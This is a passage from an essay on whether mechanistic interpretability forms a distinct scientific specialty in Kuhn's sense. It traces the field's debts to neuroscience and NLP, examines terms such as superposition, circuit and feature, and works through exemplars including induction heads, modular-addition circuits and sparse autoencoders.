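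NLP interpretability came first and passed on at least one central technique, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's history suggests that mechanistic interpretability developed much of the rest separately, in response to similar problems. They write that mechanistic interpretability moved into NLP without engaging the people already there, and that popular guides for newcomers often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. NLP researchers later complained that the new community was reinventing their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral about which field came first, but anyone can check the publication dates.

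### Neuroscience and connectionism

Sharkey makes the broadest case for a fourth parent field. He argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, and that it is "spiritually" a branch of neuroscience. On this view it has always had a paradigm, although its members often say it lacks one, and Olah and colleagues suggested the same about interpretability in 2020.

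His first example of a concept is the idea that networks represent things at all. Neuroscientists and connectionists also held that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones, as in the visual system. They also held that several representations can be added together in the same neurons, an idea Paul Smolensky developed in 1990.

The methods are also similar. Interpretability researchers look for the images or sentences that most activate a neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 when they worked out what individual cells in the visual system respond to. They also switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists do to a brain by burning or cooling parts of it. Both fields consider it a contribution to show that a neuron takes part in some interesting computation. For example, neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer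 Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

Sharkey's best evidence is sparse autoencoders, because they can be traced to specific earlier work. They address the problem that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits very hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections tangled together. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In 2022 a group at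 Anthropic studied superposition in small artificial networks, and Sharkey dates the second wave from that year.

The remedy was to write each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned collection, with strengths $f_i$. A standard version minimises

$$\left\| x - \sum_i f_i d_i \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, favours solutions in which most of the strengths are zero. Sparse autoencoders apply this idea to the activations of a neural network. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had published a version for natural images in 1996. Barez and colleagues also trace sparse autoencoders to this work, although Amodei describes them as a technique from signal processing. Both accounts may be right, since mathematical methods pass easily between fields.

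Before *Zoom In* appeared, Olah also presented its ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. The essay thanks Olshausen, and it credits another neuroscientist, Brian Wandell, with pressing the group in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus changes. The essay gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Several come from visual neuroscience. For example, as a curve is rotated, one neuron's response fades while its neighbour's grows. Olah and colleagues thought that the arguments together met the standards of evidence in neuroscience, as they understood them, so in this case at least, mechanistic interpretability clearly took a standard from neuroscience.

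Sharkey nevertheless claims too much. Researchers in many experimental sciences remove a part of something to see what stops working, so that method is not specific to neuroscience. Connectionism is an ancestor of all neural network research, so it is not a distinctive origin of mechanistic interpretability. Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations, and Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a recurrent network as it processed sentences in 1991, but machine learning in general inherited these ideas.

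Some of the methods in *Zoom In* also have no close equivalent in neuroscience. Three of the seven arguments about curve detectors rely on circuits, and for one of them the researchers built their own curve detector by setting all the weights by hand. Sharkey concedes that neuroscientists rarely study the strengths of connections, which are much harder to measure in a brain. Olah wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he knew little about neuroscience. He urged his colleagues to use advantages that neuroscientists lack, such as being able to record every neuron's response to any number of stimuli.

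Sharkey's history of polysemantic neurons creates a further problem for him. Neuroscientists had known of similar cells, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998, and Sharkey says the first wave ran into trouble because it had not adopted this idea. A community that had grown up within neuroscience should have known about it. The interpretability community seems instead to have borrowed from neuroscience when it needed to, and sometimes late. Neuroscience supplied ideas and some standards, but apparently few neuroscientists moved into the new area, which surprises Sharkey. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* describes a later keynote by Olah at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, and Amodei has urged neuroscientists to consider joining the field.

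Sharkey calls his argument "vague and handwavy" and accepts that the choice of parent field is partly subjective. He prefers neuroscience because of his route into mechanistic interpretability. Someone who sees mechanistic interpretability as part of machine learning could reasonably say that it has no paradigm yet, since it still has to gain acceptance there and establish an agreed set of facts and methods.

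Adam Shai, another researcher, agreed in a reply that computational neuroscience had made limited progress, but he blamed the lack of a good framework as well as the difficulty of experimenting on brains. His evidence, which he called weak, was that the same approach had not got very far with artificial networks either, although they are easy to experiment on. He also asked how different a method must be to count as a new paradigm. Sharkey's team was developing a technique that breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations, and Shai showed that much of Sharkey's argument for it still worked with the word "activation" put back in. Sharkey answered that he had not called the technique a new paradigm.

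Finally, Shai asked whether any of this should change what researchers do. Sharkey was unsure. He thought that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the community some time, but not a huge amount, and that mechanistic interpretability had since largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas. So his evidence about which ideas came from which fields matters more here than the dispute over paradigms.

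### A birth where fields overlap

Kuhn described new specialties as either splitting from a parent field or forming where existing fields overlap. Mechanistic interpretability fits the second description better. Its methods and standards came from vision, neuroscience and NLP, while alignment contributed most of the purpose and much of the money and recruitment. The fit is not exact, because Kuhn's examples, physical chemistry and molecular biology, suggest scientists from established disciplines working on a shared problem. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability had no established discipline, and the NLP researchers with the most relevant experience were largely absent at first.

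The best argument for the other route is that a specialty, like a species, is a population, so its parent is the group its members came from. On this view, a borrowed method is no more evidence of parentage than a borrowed word. Many members of the mechanistic interpretability community came through alignment, but this is partly true by definition if the community is defined in the narrow cultural sense. The founders' backgrounds also weaken the argument. Olah's attempts to explain neurons through their weights date from 2018, when he and his early collaborators were working on image models in industrial machine learning laboratories. Alignment turned an existing small research programme into a much larger community.

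"Second round" therefore fairly describes where the language-model community worked in 2021 and 2022, and what it would be leaving if it separated from alignment, but it poorly describes where the field came from. It also makes independence look easier to establish than it is, because a group that moves away from alignment may be returning to machine learning, where the work began. To count as a separate specialty, mechanistic interpretability also has to be distinct from machine learning and NLP interpretability.

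## Does it have a vocabulary that other fields cannot translate?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers rely heavily on the terms feature, circuit, polysemanticity and superposition. The field passes Kuhn's lexicon test only if at least some of these terms cannot be translated into the vocabulary of a neighbouring field that studies the same things.

A word with two meanings does not make a vocabulary untranslatable. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and anyone confused by this can say "riverbank". Nothing is both, so nobody has to reclassify anything. A conflict like the one over "planet" is more serious, because the two kinds share some members and would still share them under new names.

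### Polysemantic neurons

In an ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks come close to this, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that they seem to be rare in large language models. Most other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

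Barez and colleagues give a stricter definition. They call a neuron polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour in relation to both. By a concept they mean a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

The definition only makes sense where individual neurons are meaningful units, and in the residual stream they usually aren't. A researcher can rotate all the activations in the stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it to compensate. The model then computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate of the stream means something different. The hidden layer of an MLP differs because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates special. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve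 the word "neuron" for coordinates that pass through a nonlinear function individually. Their usage is compatible with the broader one common in machine learning, since every neuron in their sense is also one in the broader sense.

Neuroscientists have long studied cells with "mixed selectivity", and Sharkey treats "polysemantic" as a newer name for the same phenomenon. But he supports this only by citing a review article, and a specialist in mixed selectivity might draw finer distinctions. The causal half of Barez and colleagues' definition would also be harder to check in a brain.

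"Polysemantic" does not pass Kuhn's test, even though it depends on a prior list of concepts. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is polysemantic only if "cat" and "car" are separate concepts and "cat or car" is not a concept of its own. Neuroscientists likewise have to decide which variables a cell responds to before they can say that it mixes them. Because both fields share this difficulty, it does not prevent translation between them.

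### Superposition with three features

Superposition, the overlap of directions in a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. Give each feature a direction of length one, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

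Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and $-1/2$ with each of the others. If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the network stores them as the point $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$. To read feature $i$ back, it computes $w_i \cdot h$ and applies a ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero.

Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The three readings are $1$, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$, which become 1, 0 and 0 after the cut, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active, their readings are each $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, and the third is $-1$, which becomes 0. The output then contains the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

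The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that two or more coincide is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007,$$

or about 0.7%. If each is active half the time, the probability is 50%.

The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and always guess the average value of the third. We can compare the two arrangements by adding up the squared errors for each input, again with strengths of 0 or 1. At 5%, the average total is 0.0475 for the alternative and about 0.004 for the overlapping arrangement. At 50%, the figures are 0.25 and 0.56, so it is better to give the third feature no direction.

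Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Each input was a list of $n$ numbers, which they called features. Each number was zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

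Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimised the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance $I_i$.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how sparse they were. When the features were usually active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU did not represent more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

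The difference comes from two competing terms in the loss. For the network without a ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_i \cdot W_j\right)^2.$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, rises whenever two directions overlap, whether their inner product is positive or negative. With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. This is why the three directions in the worked example could share a plane.

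In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave networks two features to store in one dimension. They varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training ten networks at each setting. The networks tended either to ignore one feature or to store the two in opposite directions, with a sharp boundary between these outcomes. A direct calculation of the best arrangement also gave a sharp boundary, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

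These experiments show that a neural network can use superposition, and why it might. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters chose the features in advance and made them sparse. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### What later work changed

Later research has made the idea of superposition more precise and loosened its connection with polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a formal test, under which a representation is in superposition if the matrix $W^{\top}W$ has no inverse. In their own model, $W$ has fewer rows than columns, so the test is always positive when applied to every input, even if the network does not represent the surplus features. The test works only if one first leaves those features out.

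*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes these cases by estimating $r$, the effective number of features that the network represents. If $r$ is no greater than the number of dimensions $m$, the represented features can have perpendicular directions and need not overlap. If $r$ is between $m$ and the total number of features $n$, the network uses superposition but still leaves out some features. The network represents every feature only when $r = n$.

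Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. In 2024, Victor Lecomte and his co-authors showed that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls "incidental polysemanticity". A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show superposition. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in networks without superposition, so Barez and colleagues consider the superposition hypothesis unproven for large language models.

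Other researchers have used the toy model to study different problems. The 2022 paper suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests the link with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using sparsity to control the amount of superposition. It reports that superposition and robustness each affect the other. The experiment needs a toy model because measuring superposition exactly requires knowing which features the model has learned.

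Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, extend the idea from activations to weights. They think interference among weights is a central obstacle to understanding a whole model, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

"Superposition" is still easy to translate. A mathematician can restate the toy model in linear algebra, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it is closely related to compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. They also relate it to neuroscientists' distributed and population codes. These fields could adopt the word without reclassifying anything. Applying it to a real language model depends on the term "feature", and mechanistic interpretability researchers, like those in the other fields, have no agreed list of features to count.

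### Circuits

Any fixed neural network computation has a computational graph, a diagram whose nodes are operations and whose connections show which results feed into which operations. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes and connections together contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. The nodes can be features or components such as attention heads.

The field uses "circuit" in two ways. In some studies, a circuit is a minimal set of components that can reproduce an ability, such as comparing numbers, over a whole dataset. In others, it is the chain of features that leads to the model's output for a single input, like the chain from Dallas to Austin. Someone who asks for "the circuit" behind a behaviour might therefore get either of two quite different diagrams. This is only an ambiguity, and Barez and colleagues separate the two senses with the names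 "capability circuit discovery" and "query-level circuit discovery".

Machine learning researchers already know what computational graphs and subgraphs are. Mechanistic interpretability also has precedents. In the 1990s, researchers extracted the internal workings of recurrent networks as finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

Biologists have also taken up the vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses "feature" and "circuit" with their usual definitions in mechanistic interpretability. This is only modest evidence that the terms translate, because the study also uses the field's methods and may only show its vocabulary spreading to a new subject. The definition of "circuit" is better evidence. The term translates completely if a circuit's nodes are components, but only as well as "feature" does if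 they are features.

### Two ambiguities in "feature"

In ordinary machine learning, a feature is usually an input variable, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's age. In mechanistic interpretability, it is usually a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues use both senses in the same survey. They describe attribution methods as identifying the input features that most influence an output, and later define a feature as a structure inside the model. The phrase "input feature" prevents confusion. In the toy model, the two senses correspond one to one, since each input variable $x_i$ has its own direction $W_i$.

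The second ambiguity arises within mechanistic interpretability. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to what that part represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean the content, since they describe features as input properties that directions represent, but Barez and colleagues define a feature as the vehicle.

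Distinguishing the two lets researchers ask separately what a model represents and which of its parts do the representing. But the distinction takes only two words, and philosophers have long used both. Neither ambiguity suggests that the vocabulary cannot be translated into other fields' terms.

### The dispute over what a feature is

Agreement on vehicles and contents would still leave open which contents count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions.

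"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The first allows any function of the input to be a feature. The paper treats this as too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The second requires a property that people can understand. This would exclude anything unfamiliar that a model discovered, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold but that no chemist has noticed. The third defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper is written with this definition in mind, but it acknowledges that the definition is slightly circular and cautions against settling on any definition too early.

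Barez and colleagues drop the imaginary large network and define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept, and whose activation both predicts and causally affects the presence or expression of that concept. They leave open whether the structure is a direction or something more complicated, such as a curved surface, because the evidence is mixed. Adding a single direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour predictably, which supports the idea that features are directions, but other studies have found representations that no single direction describes well. They also warn that a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

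Researchers use the word even more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies four things that they call features:

- individual neurons;
- directions in activation space;
- the entries in a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary, now the dominant usage;
- the nodes of a circuit.

The word "feature" seems to fit an example from Kuhn's 1990 address. He argued that "the cat sat on the mat" has no French translation, because French has several words for floor coverings and none of them covers exactly what "mat" covers. A translator can find the right French word in each case, but no single word works in all of them. Similarly, an outsider could replace "feature" with "neuron", "direction" or "dictionary entry", depending on the context, but has no single term that works in every case.

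The comparison fails at an important point, however, because mechanistic interpretability researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature, whereas English speakers broadly agree on what counts as a mat. Adam Shai, in his reply to Sharkey, complained (forgivingly) that people use the word sloppily and often mean "representation" or "sparse autoencoder latent" (a dictionary entry). Outsiders can't translate the term into one fixed category because the people who use it have not settled on one, but this makes the term vague rather than incommensurable with another field's terms.

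### The nearest thing to a clash

Causal representation learning is the neighbouring field whose categories are most likely to be incompatible with those of mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers assume that hidden factors $z$ caused each observation $x$ through a function $x = g(z)$, and they study when they can recover those factors. For photographs, the factors might include an object's position, its colour and the lighting. A method succeeds if it recovers the true factors, apart from differences that don't matter, such as their order or scale.

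*Causality is Key* contrasts these factors with features, which it describes as meaningful pieces of information extractable from a model's activations. Calling something a feature involves no strong commitment to a hidden process that produced the data. The two appear to overlap. A network might represent an object's colour, which would be both. But it might ignore the lighting, another factor, and it might represent a useful mixture of position and colour that is not a factor.

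The difference can affect how people judge results. If a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, someone who believes in a true set of factors will ask which version is correct. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no correct version, because the best way to divide a network depends on what researchers want to explain or control.

This still falls short of the incommensurability that Kuhn described. "Factor" refers to something that caused the data, and "feature" refers to something a network represents. The same thing can be both without having to obey two incompatible sets of laws. Researchers can therefore use both words in one vocabulary, as *Causality is Key* does, and ask whether a given feature corresponds to a factor.

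The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because mechanistic interpretability researchers disagree among themselves about whether a model has a single true set of features as much as they disagree with the neighbouring field. The toy models have a correct list of features by design, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* assumes that real models have one too. Williams and colleagues criticise the search for a single true decomposition because it is common within mechanistic interpretability.

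### Defining features by mechanisms

Sharkey believes that many of the field's conceptual problems stem from the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature". His team's proposal is parameter decomposition. If $\theta$ is the list of all the network's weights, the method looks for components that satisfy

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so the method adds two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible to reproduce its behaviour, and each component should be as simple as possible. For instance, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect answers to questions that do not use that fact.

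Sharkey calls components that meet these requirements mechanisms. He then defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applies a method of this kind to the toy model of superposition, where each correct mechanism is a matrix containing one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. In the example of three features in a plane, this gives

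$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\frac{1}{2} & -\frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\frac{1}{2} & 0 \\ 0 & \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -\frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & 0 & -\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

When only the first feature is active, deleting the second and third matrices leaves the output at exactly 1, 0 and 0.

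In this case, the new definition picks out the three features that everyone already recognised. It would be more useful in a real network, where there is no agreed list of features. For example, some representations seem to need several dimensions, and researchers have no accepted way to decide where one ends and another begins. Under Sharkey's definition, the boundaries of the mechanisms would determine the boundaries of the representations. The same reasoning would apply to a representation spread across several layers. These advantages were theoretical when he described them in June 2025, and he acknowledged that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to demonstrate them. Shai's objection applies to the definition too, since one could equally define mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations.

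*Zoom In* made features fundamental, whereas Sharkey's proposal would make mechanisms fundamental and derive features from them. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) instead treat features and mechanisms as the same kind of thing, parts of a diagram of the model's structure that differ mainly in how much further they can be broken down.

Kuhn allowed members of a community to have different definitions as long as their lexicons had the same structure. These three accounts differ in structure because they disagree about which kinds are basic and how those kinds relate to one another. If one of them prevailed and other fields could not accommodate it, mechanistic interpretability might acquire a lexicon in Kuhn's full sense.

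Mechanistic interpretability does not yet have a vocabulary that other fields cannot translate. "Polysemantic" has a close equivalent in neuroscience, and mathematicians and computer scientists can restate "superposition" and "circuit" in their own terms. "Feature" is harder to translate, but mainly because the field has not agreed on a definition. Researchers still agree on many individual cases, and may agree on these more firmly than on their categories. Most would accept a curve detector in an image model as a feature, however they define the term.

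## Which model results and tools do its researchers share?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability agree on particular cases without agreeing on definitions, as Kuhn's idea of an exemplar would lead one to expect. Newcomers might learn what a feature or a circuit is from solved problems, as physics students learn to use $F = ma$. The best candidates for exemplars are induction heads, an algorithm for modular addition, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

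### Induction heads

A language model that reads ABABA should predict B. In December 2021, Anthropic researchers explained how small transformers do this in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", published in the company's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, which was simple enough to multiply out the weights and see what each path through the network contributed.

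The computation needs two heads working together. Suppose the tokens are numbered 1 to 5. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The stream at positions 2 and 4 then encodes that the current token is B and the previous one was A. At position 3, it encodes that the current token is A and the previous one was B.

The second layer contains the induction head. At position 5 the model has just read an A, and the head's query encodes that A. Its keys, however, encode the token *before* each position, because they read what the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches positions 2 and 4. The head attends to those positions, copies what it finds there, which is B both times, and raises the model's score for B as the next token. If $e(x)$ is the encoding of token $x$, the strength of the match between position $i$ and an earlier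 position $j$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(i, j) = e(x_i)^{\top} W\, e(x_{j-1}),$$

where $W$ is a matrix that gives high values when the two tokens are the same. The important part is the $j-1$. With $j$ in its place, the query would match the other As, and the head would copy A.

This is why a model with only one layer of attention cannot form the circuit. It also means that attention patterns can mislead when read naively. Someone who looked only at the induction head would see that it attends to B, but not that it does so because of the match with A.

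The researchers tested their account on sequences of random tokens repeated several times. Ordinary knowledge of which words follow which is useless there, but the heads still attended to the right places. (The team later corrected a diagram of how the heads combine, after finding a bug in its own software.)

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, went on to propose the much bolder hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed an attention head and recorded the effect.

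In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

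Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at one position with the key before it,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a proportion that the model learns. This does the previous-token head's job for it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did to any great extent, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the in-context learning.

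Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence only for small attention-only models. Their evidence for full-scale models was much weaker, with no ablations and as few as 15 training snapshots. They accepted that some other development, such as the models first learning to combine layers, might have produced both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

Later researchers have mostly studied how the circuit forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small network on a task with sequences like "A 0 B 1 A", where the right answer is 0. When induction heads formed, accuracy jumped to 99.99%. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while leaving the induction circuit intact, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved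 for a simplified transformer that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that three dimensions were enough to account for the induction head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so it takes about four times as long when the context is doubled.

Others have questioned whether the head is the right unit of analysis. Barez and colleagues describe analyses that found induction spread across many interacting features, with the heads forming only part of a larger circuit. Students can still learn from the original case how to propose an algorithm, work out what weights it would require, test it on inputs unlike anything in training, and remove the parts to see what breaks.

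### Modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Small transformers that learn it memorise their training examples quickly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. This pattern is called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of one-layer transformers to find out what they had learned. One of their settings used a clock with 113 hours.

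The networks had learned to add by rotating. Let $p$ be the number of hours, choose a whole number $k$, and set $w = 2\pi k / p$. The network represents each input $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. It then combines the two inputs according to the school identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb,$$

which give the point for the sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by

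$$\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is largest, at exactly 1, when $c$ is the correct answer.

One circle is not enough in practice. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, an answer that is wrong by one hour scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. With $k = 40$, the same mistake scores $-0.61$, but a mistake of 17 hours scores 0.99, compared with 0.59 at $k = 1$. Adding the scores from several circles leaves the right answer well ahead. The networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used three to eight frequencies (values of $k$), according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

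Nanda and colleagues checked the account against the weights and activations and by deleting particular frequencies. They also used it to follow training, computing one loss with only the important frequencies kept and another with those frequencies removed. According to Stanford's 2026 slides, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, after an initial phase of memorisation, the loss without the important frequencies rises and the loss with only those frequencies starts to fall. The network is therefore already moving to the general algorithm while it still fails on new examples. The sudden improvement on those examples comes later in this gradual process, when the network removes what it memorised.

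This result resembles a physics exemplar more closely than anything else in the field, because later researchers have solved new problems by recognising them as versions of it. Multiplication is the best example. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) described operations other than addition as difficult to analyse exactly, and used summary measures of the frequencies instead. In multiplication, these frequencies looked dense and disorderly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they looked this way because they were computed with a mathematical tool suited to addition.

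On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 on this clock. This matches the ordinary product, since $12 = 7 + 5$. Once the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the network's representation became sparse again, and they could interpret its algorithm as adding exponents.

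Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of model and other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network to add numbers shown as pictures, followed Nanda and colleagues' analysis, and found periodic features combined by the same identities. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other group operations, such as ways of shuffling objects. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studied sums of up to five numbers and found that grokking weakened as the number of inputs grew.

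*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews evidence that networks learn different mechanisms for addition in different training settings, and that simple MLPs use many more frequencies than transformers do. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover these cases. The rotation algorithm is well understood, but the networks that use it may not be typical.

The modular addition result is easy to repeat. *Grokking on modular addition*, a set of training runs shared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, uses 113 numbers and trains on 30% of the possible sums. The whole run takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor, or three hours without one. The case also appears in teaching outside computer science, for example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

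### Sparse autoencoders

Both results concern small networks performing a narrow task. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to find features in models that do many things at once, where superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret.

An SAE has two parts. For a list of activations $h$, the encoder computes the strengths $z$ of a much larger number of features, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

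$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\, z.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the feature directions. Training minimises the two-part loss from earlier, $\| h - \hat{h} \|_2^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the strengths.

The penalty uses the sum of the strengths because the number of active features, the more natural choice, doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it can't guide training. Penalising the sum creates two problems. First, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would leave $\hat{h}$ the same at half the penalty, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Second, the penalty lowers all strengths. If one feature has a true strength of $x$, the SAE minimises $(x - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. With $x = 1$ and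 $\lambda = 0.2$, $z$ is 0.9.

Researchers have designed several variants to avoid this shrinkage. A top-$k$ SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any strength above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues find no variant that is best for every purpose, and report that better reconstruction does not reliably lead to better results when the SAE is used.

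The founding papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) date from 2023. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, while Hoagy Cunningham's group applied the method to other small language models. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than neurons. Work on commercial models followed in 2024, when Adly Templeton and others trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

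Newcomers learn from this work to collect activations from a chosen place in the model, train an SAE on them, and look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly. They then guess what the feature represents, and suppress or amplify it to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expected.

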